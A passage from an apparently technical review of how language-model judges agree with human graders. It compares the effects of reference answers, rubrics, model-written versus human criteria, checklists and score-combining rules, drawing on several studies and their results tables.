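The researchers tried four changes to the prompt, all with GPT-4o. Telling the judge to base its verdict solely on the reference worked best against random swaps overall, but it only cut the loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1. Worked examples of swapped references made little difference. Asking for reasoning before the verdict reduced the loss from plausible swaps on all four datasets, but it increased the loss from random swaps on three of them, reaching 66.2 points on SciQ. Taking a majority vote over several reasoned verdicts had similar effects.

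Reasoning can lead a judge to the wrong verdict, as one transcript shows. The question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped reference and the answer being graded are both "Bing Russell". The judge rejects the reference in favor of the true enemy, Shere Khan, and marks the answer incorrect. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had changed a correct verdict to an incorrect one, and the judge had overridden the reference this way in all of them.

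Whether this is a fault is debatable. A person might also hesitate to mark "Bing Russell" correct, and the study did not have people grade the same items. It measures how closely a judge follows the reference, which helps the judge match human labels only when the reference is right.

### When the reference is wrong or incomplete

A judge that follows its reference closely will repeat the reference's mistakes. Some prompts make this more likely. For example, the prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for systems that check answers against references, includes the instruction "Don't verify the correctness of the answer by yourself". This instruction guards against the behaviour of GPT-4o in the swapping test, but it also stops the judge from noticing a bad reference. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, planting mistakes in the references lowered the judges' agreement with human graders.

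Incomplete and outdated references are probably more common than references that are simply false. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured their effect on EVOUNA, a collection of answers to factual questions, each labeled correct or incorrect based on the dataset's list of accepted answers. Two people checked 400 answers by looking up the facts, without seeing that list. From these checks, the researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect are factually correct, while only about 4% of those labeled correct are wrong.

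A judge that sees only the reference list can fail correct answers that the list omits. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave yes-or-no verdicts using an incomplete list, it failed about 20% of the factually correct answers and passed about 3% of the wrong ones. This made it much too strict, whereas judges without a reference tend to be too lenient.

If the human graders use the same incomplete list as the judge, they reject the same correct answers, so these errors show up only when some of the graders check the facts independently.

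Feng and colleagues propose a grading procedure called FactForm. The judge accepts an answer that matches the reference, but checks one that does not against a short factual note. A model prepares this note from Wikipedia, given only the question. If the note does not settle the matter, the judge uses its own knowledge. It records these decisions on a fixed form, and a program converts the form into a score between 0 and 1.

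FactForm's average error on correct answers was 0.082, compared with 0.198 for the yes-or-no judge. It gave more credit to wrong answers, with an average error of 0.073 compared with 0.027. Averaging the two errors gives 0.077 for FactForm and 0.112 for the yes-or-no judge.

FactForm costs about four times as much per answer, and with GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge, its average error was no lower than that of ordinary prompts. On the answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the ordinary judge was more accurate. FactForm is therefore worthwhile mainly when the references are old or incomplete, which a team can find out by checking the facts behind a sample of failed answers.

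### When the reference is one acceptable answer among many

A correct reference can still make a judge too strict, because a good answer may be shorter, vaguer or worded differently. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two people graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions using the official answers. The judge's pass-or-fail verdict matched theirs on 88.3% of the answers, was stricter on 10.8% and was more lenient on only 0.9%. Some of the answers that only the judge failed were consistent with the facts but less specific than it required.

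*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports the same imbalance on 200 short answers in several languages, with labels that count translations and alternative spellings as correct. The judge disagreed with 14 of the labels, and in 13 of those cases it had rejected a correct answer. These errors also lowered the study's main result, which is how much a cue helps models recall facts. The judge underestimated accuracy by 6.3 points without the cue and 9.3 points with it, so it put the cue's benefit at 20.1 points, when the labels suggest about 23.

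The problem is worse for tasks such as summarising, where two good answers may share little content. Suppose a news article reports that a bridge will close in March, that the repairs will take eight months and that buses will use the ring road. The reference summary is "The bridge will close in March for repairs." A judge has to find the factual errors in a three-sentence summary of the same article.

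| Sentence | Article | Reference summary | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge will close in March. | Supports it | Supports it | No error |
| Buses will use the ring road. | Supports it | Does not mention it | No error |
| The repairs will take two years. | Contradicts it | Does not mention it | Error |

With only the reference, the judge cannot determine which sentence is correct, the one about buses or the one about the repairs, because the reference mentions neither claim. It will mark down the correct sentence if it flags every unsupported claim, and miss the false one if it accepts such claims.

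The article can settle the question because it is the source material, which the answer has to be faithful to. Source material can also be a set of retrieved passages or a contract. A reference answer is only an example of what someone might write from that material. The two are easy to confuse in a prompt because both appear as blocks of trusted text next to the answer being judged.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* compared them directly on FRANK, a set of news summaries in which people labelled each sentence as factually correct or not. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for errors in the same summaries under four conditions. Precision here is the share of flagged sentences that contained an error.

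| Shown with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 0.544 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 0.535 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 0.739 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 0.579 | 70% |

The judge did no better with the reference alone than with neither the reference nor the article. Adding the reference to the article removed 82% of the precision the judge had gained from the article. With both texts, the judge missed fewer errors than with the article alone, but it wrongly flagged more than twice as many correct sentences.

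The paper suggests that the judge relies on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the relevant passage in an article. This is a guess, although when the judge is given both the article and the reference, its false alarms look more like those it raises with the reference alone than those it raises with the article alone. Two repeat runs gave nearly the same figures.

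The result still comes from one dataset and one judge, a model from 2025. The paper's three authors work at a company, Hosho, and built the study around a theory from cybernetics. Most of the quantitative predictions they derived from it in advance failed, so the measurements are more convincing than the theory. Both of their predictions about references on FRANK held, but they made the one about combining the reference with the article after seeing the results for the reference alone.

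References worked well in the same paper when each question had only one correct answer. For those questions, adding the reference to a background passage raised balanced accuracy by about 0.05 instead of lowering it. The judge caught 88% of the wrong answers with the reference alone and 85% with the passage alone.

References can still help with some open tasks, despite the news result. Shi and colleagues found that references, with a prompt explaining how to use them, helped weaker judges choose the response people preferred. An example of good work is more relevant to choosing the better of two responses than to finding factual errors. A judge checking facts in a summary should have the article and probably not the reference.

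The source must also match the question. In another test from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, the judge checked answers that a system had written from retrieved passages. It raised 7.5 false complaints per error-free answer when given the correct passages, 12.4 when given none, and 20.9 when given passages for a different question.

### Testing a judge with control answers

Submitting control answers, whose correct scores are known in advance, is an easy way to detect some of these failures before a judge grades anything important. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of 81 German public-law exam cases. Three open-weight models grade each essay from 0 to 100 against reference solutions that average about 7,000 words, and the benchmark uses the median score.

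| Control answer | Median score | What a different score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution itself | 100 | The judge overrides the reference or cannot use the top of the scale |
| The reference solution to another case | 0 | The judge rewards length, structure or legal style |
| The facts of the case, repeated without analysis | 0 | The judge rewards text on the right topic |

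Another case's solution is a particularly useful control because it is an expert text with the right form but the wrong content. A judge that gives it a middling score is not really using the reference.

Zubaer and colleagues point out that these controls are easy cases. A judge with the reference in its prompt can recognise a copy of it, or a solution to some other case, without knowing any law. The controls show that the judge scores correctly at the ends of the scale, but most real essays fall between them, and the benchmark has no human grades to check those essays' scores against.

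The researchers also had Claude Opus 5 grade 21 of the essays. It ranked them much as the panel did, with a correlation of 0.85. The two agreed closely on the weakest essays, but Opus gave the better ones lower scores than the panel did, apparently because it penalised invented legal provisions and reversed conclusions more heavily. The panel may therefore have been too lenient about serious errors, even though it passed all three controls. Having the panel grade a copy of the reference answer with one such error added would test this more directly.

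Having the judge grade the reference itself as an answer can also fail to reveal that it overrides references, because the references in the test may match its own knowledge. In Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-4o accepted 96.3% of the SciQ answers that restated a correct reference. The problem appeared only with references that contradicted its knowledge, so a useful control is to pair a deliberately false reference with an answer that repeats it.

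None of GPBAM's controls tests whether the judge accepts a good answer that differs from the reference. Under its prompt, judges should credit such differences only if they are legally sound, but they may still miss a sound alternative. To test that, someone who knows the subject has to write or approve a few answers that reach a defensible result in a different way. These answers take more work to prepare than the other controls, but for open tasks they are the most likely to show that a judge is too strict.

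## Does a written rubric raise agreement, and which parts of it matter?

A rubric describes what makes any answer good, while a reference answer shows the judge only one example, so a rubric can still help when good answers have little in common. But the term "rubric" covers several kinds of text, and some may be more useful to a judge than others.

### The parts of a rubric

The table shows a short rubric for judging stories. Its criterion, definition and anchors follow a rubric that *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) took from a story dataset's guidelines. The example and the general advice are invented.

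| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Named criterion | Logicality |
| Definition | How far the story obeys common sense |
| Score anchors | 1: full of absurdities. 3: roughly makes sense. 5: makes complete sense |
| Example | A story in which a man drowns on Monday and goes to work on Tuesday, with no explanation, scores 2 |
| General advice | Be objective, and do not favour a story because it is long |

The general advice would fit almost any judging task. The other parts tell the judge something about this one.

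### Removing one part at a time

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran the most direct test of these parts. They used BiGGen-Bench, which covers nine kinds of open-ended task, including reasoning and tool use, and has detailed, human-written criteria for each question. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored answers by three older models from 1 to 5. The full prompt contained a reference answer that would score 5, the criteria and a description of each of the five scores, and the judge wrote feedback before its score. The researchers ran each prompt five times, averaged the scores and correlated the averages with human scores.

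| Prompt contains | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Removing the criteria lowered both judges' correlation with human raters more than removing the reference did. Removing both lowered it by far more than the sum of the two separate losses (for GPT-4o, 0.179 compared with 0.103). So the criteria and the reference partly substitute for each other, since both show the judge what a good answer to the particular question contains. With the reference alone, both judges kept more than half of the full benefit, and with the criteria alone they kept at least 80%. The paper gives no margins of error, so the smallest differences, such as GPT-4o's loss of 0.028 without the reference, are less certain.

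The prompts without question-specific criteria still used the general MT-Bench instructions, which include a short list of qualities. The drop from 0.638 to 0.487 therefore comes from replacing criteria written for the question with general ones.

Measuring agreement between repeated runs would not have revealed this loss, because GPT-4o's scores were almost as consistent from run to run even though they were further from the human scores. Krippendorff's alpha across its five runs was 0.908 with the full prompt and 0.896 with neither the criteria nor the reference.

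Yamauchi and colleagues also tested rubrics that described only some of the scores. Describing only scores 1 and 5 gave the highest correlation with human scores, though the difference from describing all five was small. Leaving out the middle descriptions could save a good deal of writing, but a team with a pass mark in the middle of the scale should first check that the judge's middle scores match people's, because a high correlation doesn't show that they do.

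Averaging several scores helped about as much as the reference answer did. A single deterministic score, for which the model always picks the most likely next word, correlated with human scores at 0.635 for GPT-4o and 0.593 for Llama. Using the mean of five sampled scores raised these correlations to 0.666 and 0.641. Taking the median or the most common score gained less, and when Llama had no criteria, both did slightly worse than the single score. When the sampled scores are split between 4 and 5, the mean can fall between them, whereas the median and the most common score are usually whole numbers. Averaging requires five calls to the judge for each answer.

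Written reasoning made almost no difference with the full prompt. GPT-4o reached 0.666 when it wrote feedback first and 0.664 when it gave only a score. Reasoning helped mainly when the prompt had neither criteria nor a reference answer, where the figures were 0.487 with feedback and 0.422 without.

### Where detailed instructions added little

Murugadoss and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about rubrics. They tested judges without reference answers on eight datasets covering 34 criteria in total. They had the judges rate the text's general quality with one prompt, named the criterion in another, and in the full rubric added a definition and score anchors from the dataset's annotation guidelines. They then averaged 20 scores per item and correlated the averages with human scores.

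| Judge | General quality | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, naming the criterion added 0.054, and the definition and anchors added 0.001. This supports the paper's conclusion that detailed instructions help little, at least for the strongest judge of the time. The two smallest models gained more than 0.05 from the definition and anchors, while Phi-3 lost 0.033.

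The effect also varied by task. On two sets of creative stories, the definition and anchors raised the average correlation from 0.273 to 0.340 and from 0.262 to 0.318. On step-by-step reasoning problems, they raised it from 0.349 to 0.392. On news summaries and chatbot conversations, they added less than 0.01. For fluency, the correlation was about 0.31 with all three prompts. A model can learn roughly what people mean by fluent writing from its training text, but not how one group of raters scored "surprise" or "empathy" in a story.

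The largest gain was on harmlessness, where the correlation rose from 0.486 with the general prompt to 0.928 with the full rubric. That gain probably rests on very few items. A crude measure of how predictable each text was to the model, which involved no judging, had a correlation of exactly 1.000 with the human harmlessness scores, which would be extraordinary in a large sample.

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested longer instructions on a much simpler task. Eleven language models marked answers to trivia questions as correct or incorrect, always with reference answers in the prompt. The four prompts ranged from about 45 to 301 tokens (words or pieces of words). The only instruction in the short ones was to give a verdict, while the long ones added rules, such as failing any answer less specific than the reference. As prompts got longer, agreement with human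 graders rose slightly for the three best judges, GPT-4 Turbo and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but fell for the weaker judges.

Thakur and colleagues suggest that weaker judges could not follow so many instructions at once. But both long prompts contain conflicting instructions about the verdict. In one, the judge must evaluate the answer as "True" or "False" and then output only "correct" or "incorrect". The other also allows only those two words, but later lists "maybe correct" and "maybe incorrect" as options. The weaker judges may have had trouble with these contradictions rather than the length. The small models in Murugadoss and colleagues' study mostly did better with a longer rubric, so the evidence that long prompts confuse weak judges is not very strong.

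The same study suggests that a rule about specificity might help. The human graders were told to fail answers that were less specific than the reference, such as "December" for "December 20", but the short prompt used for the main results did not include this rule. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were not specific enough. The study compared the four prompts on overall agreement, which cannot show whether adding the rule fixed these errors.

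### Do task-specific criteria explain the difference?

These studies look less contradictory when we compare the instructions they added. The table gives the change in agreement for GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo. It uses Yamauchi and colleagues' results without a reference answer, because Murugadoss and colleagues did not supply one either.

| Study | Short prompt | Detailed prompt adds | Agreement with people |
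|---|---|---|---|
| Yamauchi and colleagues | General qualities | Criteria and anchors written for each question | 0.487 to 0.638 |
| Murugadoss and colleagues | General quality | A criterion and anchors shared by a whole dataset | 0.414 to 0.469 |
| Thakur and colleagues | Question and reference answers | Rules for matching an answer to a reference | Slight rise |

Agreement rose most when the rubric contained information that the judge could not easily have supplied itself. Criteria written for one question specify what its answer should include, while a criterion shared by a whole dataset only identifies the quality to look for. Rules for matching answers mostly describe what a capable judge would have done anyway. Murugadoss and colleagues' results are consistent with this pattern, since a full rubric raised agreement more for unusual criteria than for familiar ones.

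This explanation is plausible but unproven. The three studies used different items and different versions of GPT-4, and the third measured agreement with a statistic similar to kappa instead of a correlation. A direct test would have one judge grade the same answers with general, dataset-wide and question-specific criteria, which none of the studies did.

A recent experiment fits the explanation. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether clearer wording helps when the criteria stay the same. The five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They first graded a sample of items on each clause of a rubric. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses on which they disagreed most, sometimes adding example texts that all five had passed or failed. It was instructed not to add new concepts and was given no human labels.

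On news summaries, the rewritten rubric raised Krippendorff's alpha among the five judges by 0.069, but their rank correlation with expert ratings changed by only −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). Rewriting the same number of other clauses barely raised agreement among the judges, so the gain depended on which clauses were rewritten. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, the rewriting had no clear effect on agreement among the judges or with the experts. The rewriting gave the judges no new information about what the experts wanted, so it could only help them interpret the rubric in the same way, which was not necessarily the experts' way.

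Examples that come from people can supply some of that information. According to Han and Kim's summary, *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that representative examples and added context tend to increase judges' agreement with human raters. Mukherjee and colleagues tested judges from three open model families on health advice in Indian languages. Adding examples to the prompt raised the average correlation with human scores from 0.081 to 0.122, which is still very low.

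### Who should write the rubric?

Writing criteria for every question is expensive, so many teams have a model do it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured in *RubricBench* how much this lowers agreement with human raters. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers labelled with human preferences, covering chat, coding, science, safety and instruction-following. For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote two to ten yes-or-no checks without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists.

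Each judge then chose the better answer under three conditions: with no rubric, with one it had written itself, and with the human one. The table shows how often it chose the answer that people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
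| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Judges' agreement with people was 22 to 28 points higher with human-written rubrics than with rubrics the judges wrote themselves, and the gap was about the same for stronger and weaker models. GPT-4o mini with a human rubric agreed with people more often than Gemini 3 Pro did with its own. Krumdick and colleagues found a similar pattern with expert reference answers.

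One instruction shows how a model-written rubric goes wrong. A user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries to the format of another database, MongoDB, and handles all cases. Handling all cases is not realistic, so the human rubric requires the answer to say so and to define which queries it covers. The model-written rubric instead requires the code to handle all cases and to use particular libraries that the user never mentioned. With this rubric, the judge prefers an answer that falsely claims to handle everything over one that states its limits.

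Zhang and colleagues compared the criteria generated by five rubric-writing methods with human criteria. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they generated matched no human one. An unmatched criterion may still be good, but it can lead the judge to give less weight to the requirement that decides the case.

Adding human criteria raised accuracy, but generating more criteria with the model did not. When GPT-4o mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy went from 48.0% to 46.8%. With two randomly chosen human criteria per instruction, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%, compared with 58.0% using a full rubric it generated itself. With eight, it reached 85.3%. A team with limited time can evidently gain a lot by writing down even a couple of essential requirements.

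The benchmark shows that human criteria help a great deal on difficult comparisons, but the gap of 22 to 28 points is probably smaller on ordinary answers. The researchers chose pairs that would mislead a judge, for example because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. They also kept pairs for which judges' written reasoning contained several errors. This selection explains why two judges without a rubric scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

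Human rubrics did not remove every error either. In one case, the rubric required complete code that the user could paste in directly. The judge noted that one answer lacked this but still chose it for its better explanation, treating the requirement as one consideration among several.

Newer methods for writing rubrics have not closed the gap. The method in *Rubricon* (2026) refines a model-written rubric over two rounds, and its rubrics matched expert ones more closely than those of earlier methods on all four benchmarks tested. But it beat the next-best method by only half a percentage point at choosing the answers that people preferred on RubricBench, and agreement was fairly low for all the methods. Having a model elaborate on human criteria can lower agreement with people, as it did in ResearchRubrics, an earlier benchmark that Han and Kim cite.

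*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) found more encouraging results when five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote criteria for four datasets. The models usually proposed five to eight criteria per dataset. For instruction-following and open-domain conversation, most of these matched criteria in the human rubrics. The match was weaker for news summaries and varied widely between models for biomedical summaries.

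This does not really conflict with RubricBench. Siro and colleagues asked for criteria that apply to a whole dataset, such as coherence and relevance, which a model can easily name. RubricBench requires the specific conditions that one instruction imposes, including those the user left unstated. Models seem to be best at writing the criteria that a judge needs least, since dataset-wide criteria added little in Murugadoss and colleagues' study.

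Siro and colleagues also had all five models apply criteria written by one of them. On conversations, the models gave fairly similar scores, with intraclass correlations between 0.73 and 0.81 for Llama's criteria. On biomedical summaries, every correlation was below 0.2. The paper concludes that each model has its own "evaluation dialect", but the models also agreed little on those summaries when they used the human rubric (0.10 to 0.31). The low agreement seems to be due more to the difficulty of judging biomedical summaries than to who wrote the criteria. The study used only 50 items per dataset, and it reports correlations with human scores only for the human rubrics, so it cannot show whether model-written criteria raise or lower agreement with people.

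### The limit set by subjective criteria

Even a careful human rubric leaves room for taste, and judges fall further short of people on subjective criteria. Mukherjee and colleagues measured this shortfall by comparing judges with a held-out rater. They report it as an angle, θ = arccos |r|, where r is the correlation with the average of the other two raters. A smaller angle means closer agreement. The table converts their average angles back into approximate correlations.

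| Criterion | Held-out person | Average judge | Gap in angle | Mean score of five judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality (objective) | 0.55 | 0.49 | 4.3° | 0.63 |
| Acceptable language (subjective) | 0.43 | 0.25 | 11.0° | 0.38 |
| Made-up content (subjective) | 0.44 | 0.29 | 9.3° | 0.41 |

The last column shows that adding judges only partly solves the problem. On task quality, the mean of the five judges matched the two raters better than a third person did. On the subjective criteria, it matched them less well than a third person did, even with the advantage of averaging, so the judges must share the remaining error. The researchers extrapolate that no number of similar judges would reach the human level on either subjective criterion, though the predicted gap for made-up content is less than one degree.

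Mukherjee and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs only human scores:

d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the amount of variation along one independent pattern in the raters' scores. With three raters, d is 1 if their scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 3 if they are unrelated and vary equally. The value of d was about 2.1 for task quality and 2.4 for the subjective criteria. If the three raters vary equally and every pair has the same correlation r, the formula reduces to 3 / (1 + 2r²). The human correlations, 0.47 for task quality and about 0.36 for the two subjective criteria, give almost exactly 2.1 and 2.4, so d adds little information beyond the ordinary human ceiling. Where raters agree less with one another, that ceiling is lower, but a judge may still fall short of it.

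The comparison includes only one objective criterion, and its five judges are no longer current. However, the newer GPT-5.5's scores for the health advice correlated with human scores at only 0.123 across clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. That dataset pools its annotators' scores, so this figure can't be compared with how well the annotators agreed with each other.

Language-model judges of research plans also agree with human raters more on some criteria than on others. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts rated each of 100 samples, as did judges including GPT-5 Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4. The judges agreed with the experts' majority 78% to 84% of the time on whether a plan addressed the stated requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time on whether it was clear how to carry the plan out.

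## Should the criteria be judged together, separately or as a checklist?

Most rubrics have several criteria, and a judge can apply them in at least four ways. Suppose a customer asks a shop when a refund will arrive and what to do if it does not. The shop replies: "We sent your refund on 3 May. It takes up to ten working days, so there is no point in writing again before then." The rubric covers accuracy, completeness, clarity and politeness. The verdicts in the table are invented.

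| Method | What the judge does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | Reads all four criteria and gives one score from 1 to 5 | 4 |
| All criteria in one call | Scores the four criteria in turn in a single response | 5, 3, 5, 3 |
| One call per criterion | Sees one criterion at a time and scores it | 5, 3, 5, 2 |
| Checklist | Answers five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply says what to do if the money does not arrive | 3 of 5 |

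The first method is holistic grading and the other three are analytic. In the second, the judge scores all the criteria in one call, so giving clarity a 5 may lead it to score politeness higher too. Using a separate call for each criterion prevents this, but the judge has to read the whole text again each time.

### Combining the verdicts

Analytic grading also needs a rule for combining several verdicts into one result. A second reply that is vaguer about the dates but kinder might score 3, 3, 4 and 4.

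| Rule | First reply (5, 3, 5, 2) | Second reply (3, 3, 4, 4) | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.75 | 3.5 | First |
| Average, with politeness counted twice | 3.4 | 3.6 | Second |
| Lowest score | 2 | 3 | Second |
| Pareto dominance | Higher on two criteria | Higher on one | Neither |

Under Pareto dominance, one answer ranks above another only if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. The judge's scores are the same in every row, so any difference in which answer wins comes from the rule alone.

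Checklists raise the same problem. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source program for grading with rubrics, give each item a weight and allow penalties:

score = (weights of the items met − penalties incurred) / (sum of the positive weights)

The program limits the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose the date and the waiting time each have a weight of 3, advice on what to do next has 2, plain language has 1, and a rude remark subtracts 2. The first reply then scores (3 + 3 + 1 − 2) / 9, or 0.56. If an answer had to satisfy every item, this reply would fail. When human raters have given overall scores to a sample of answers, a team can test which rule best reproduces those scores.

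### Separate calls and edited rubrics

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh and colleagues compared these methods on student essays and on answers to instructions, using two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, as judges. The essays came from a well-known dataset and answered three writing prompts. Human raters had scored them overall and on four or five criteria.

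The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which takes pairs of essays and checks whether the judge and the humans put them in the same order:

τ = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

C is the number of pairs that the judge and the humans order the same way, and D is the number they order differently. T₁ is the number of pairs that only the judge leaves tied, and T₂ is the number that only the humans leave tied. Tau is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for opposite ones.

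Each judge scored the criteria in three ways: all in one call, in separate calls, and in separate calls with an edited rubric. The edited rubric added background and three example essays with high, middling and low human scores. The table shows tau for the first writing prompt, which asked for an argument.

| Criterion | GPT-4o: one call | Separate | Separate, edited | Llama: one call | Separate | Separate, edited |
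|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.464 | 0.474 | 0.552 | 0.559 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Organisation | 0.448 | 0.497 | 0.544 | 0.524 | 0.547 | 0.529 |
| Word choice | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.455 | 0.459 | 0.553 | 0.512 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
| Conventions | 0.388 | 0.362 | 0.472 | 0.477 | 0.491 | 0.487 |

The researchers tested the differences with 1,000 bootstrap samples and widened the intervals because they were comparing three versions. Separate calls gave Llama significantly higher agreement than a single call on 11 of the 13 combinations of criterion and writing prompt, across all three prompts. For GPT-4o, separate calls were better on six combinations and the single call was better on four.

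The edits raised GPT-4o's agreement significantly on all 13. Llama's agreement rose on two, fell on three and did not clearly change on the other eight. All three falls were on the first writing prompt, where Llama's agreement without the edits was already about as high as GPT-4o's with them, so Llama may have had less to gain from the examples. The edited version added examples and context together, so the results cannot show which helped.

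Only the judge used the edited rubric. The human scores came from existing datasets, whose raters had used the original instructions. The experiment therefore shows that a judge may need different instructions than the human raters had in order to reproduce their scores. It cannot show whether people would agree more with the judge, or with each other, if they also used the edited rubric.

For overall scores, the original rubrics came with 10 to 18 example essays. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement on two writing prompts (from 0.437 to 0.387 on the first) and raised it on the third, from 0.629 to 0.644. Only the first two prompts' original examples explained why each essay earned its score, so the explanations may have helped more than the extra examples.

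### Why one call can go wrong

Separating the criteria mattered much more for instruction-following. Three experts answered yes-or-no questions about 250 responses, such as whether a response met a particular requirement. GPT-4o's tau with the experts was 0.167 when it answered all the questions about a response in one call and 0.464 when it answered them separately. Llama's tau was 0.166 in one call and 0.445 separately. The judges mostly answered "yes" in the single call, but when they answered the questions separately, their proportion of "yes" answers was closer to the experts'.

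Adding examples hardly changed these results, which were 0.471 for GPT-4o and 0.426 for Llama with the examples included. In the essay test, the examples answered the same writing prompt as the essay being graded, but here they came from other instructions with other questions, so they could give the judge little help with the case it was judging.

When the same judges gave one overall score, tau was 0.536 for GPT-4o and 0.470 for Llama. The judges' overall scores were compared with the experts' overall scores, not with the experts' yes-or-no answers, so this does not prove that overall scoring is better.

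Newer judges also lose accuracy when they check several items at once, at least in long texts. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2025 and 2026, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. On research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens, combining several checklist items in one call made little consistent difference. On coding-agent logs averaging about 49,000 tokens, every model became less accurate once a call contained four or five items, often by more than ten percentage points. The evidence for one item may be scattered over dozens of steps in such a log, and the judge has to search for each item's evidence separately.

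*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also found that judging one item at a time was more accurate than judging a whole checklist, but its benchmark favours that result. The researchers had four models grade whole checklists and kept only the items on which the models disagreed. The models then graded those items again, one at a time, and where they all agreed, their verdict became the correct label.

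The best instruction length may also depend on how many criteria the judge scores. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that detailed guidelines produced higher agreement than keywords when judges gave each essay one overall score, but that keywords usually worked better when judges scored several criteria.

### How strict combining rules lower agreement

Huynh and colleagues also compared overall scores with combined criterion scores, using Pareto dominance to rank the essays. This rule cannot rank two essays if each is better on a different criterion, but an overall score usually can. Suppose overall scores rank all of 100 pairs, and Pareto dominance ranks 60 of them in the same order and leaves 40 tied. Tau is then only 60 / √(60 × 100), or 0.77, even though no pair is ranked in opposite orders. A disagreement on a single criterion can also turn a clear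 win into a tie.

Even human raters' overall scores matched the combined human criterion scores imperfectly under this rule, with tau ranging from 0.59 to 0.68. Different people gave the two sets of scores, and the criteria did not fully overlap. For instance, raters using one overall rubric were instructed to ignore spelling and grammar, which the separate criteria included.

Huynh and colleagues chose Pareto dominance because it avoids guessing how much each criterion should count, and they regard the result as a lower bound. For instruction-following they used the share of items met, which they suggest is weak because it counts a trivial requirement as much as a vital one. Their main results use only one rule for each task, so they do not show how much a better rule would raise agreement.

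### When the single rubric won

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, make the case against splitting. They compared five methods:

- Single rubric: the judge receives the whole rubric and gives one score.
- List of items: the judge checks each required point in a separate call, and a program adds up the points.
- Decomposition: a model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a program sets their weights.
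- Metaprompting: a model rewrites the rubric to make it clearer and more detailed.
- Prompt optimisation: a program called DSPy searches for the wording that gives the smallest error on synthetic examples.

The test material was 235 student essays, 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests, 48 answers to biology questions and a set of logs from AI agents trying to order DNA. Experts or trained raters had graded all of it. The judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku and four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini version of each), so they are now at least a generation old. The table gives the average distance between the judge's score and the human score across all five judges, as a percentage of the scale, so lower is better.

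| Material | Single rubric | Split criteria | Metaprompting | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 12.9 | 15.6 (decomposition) | 13.5 | 25.8 |
| Harmful requests | 11.9 | 25.7 (decomposition) | 45.4 | 20.5 |
| Biology answers | 16.8 | 14.6 (list of items) | 18.2 | 21.5 |
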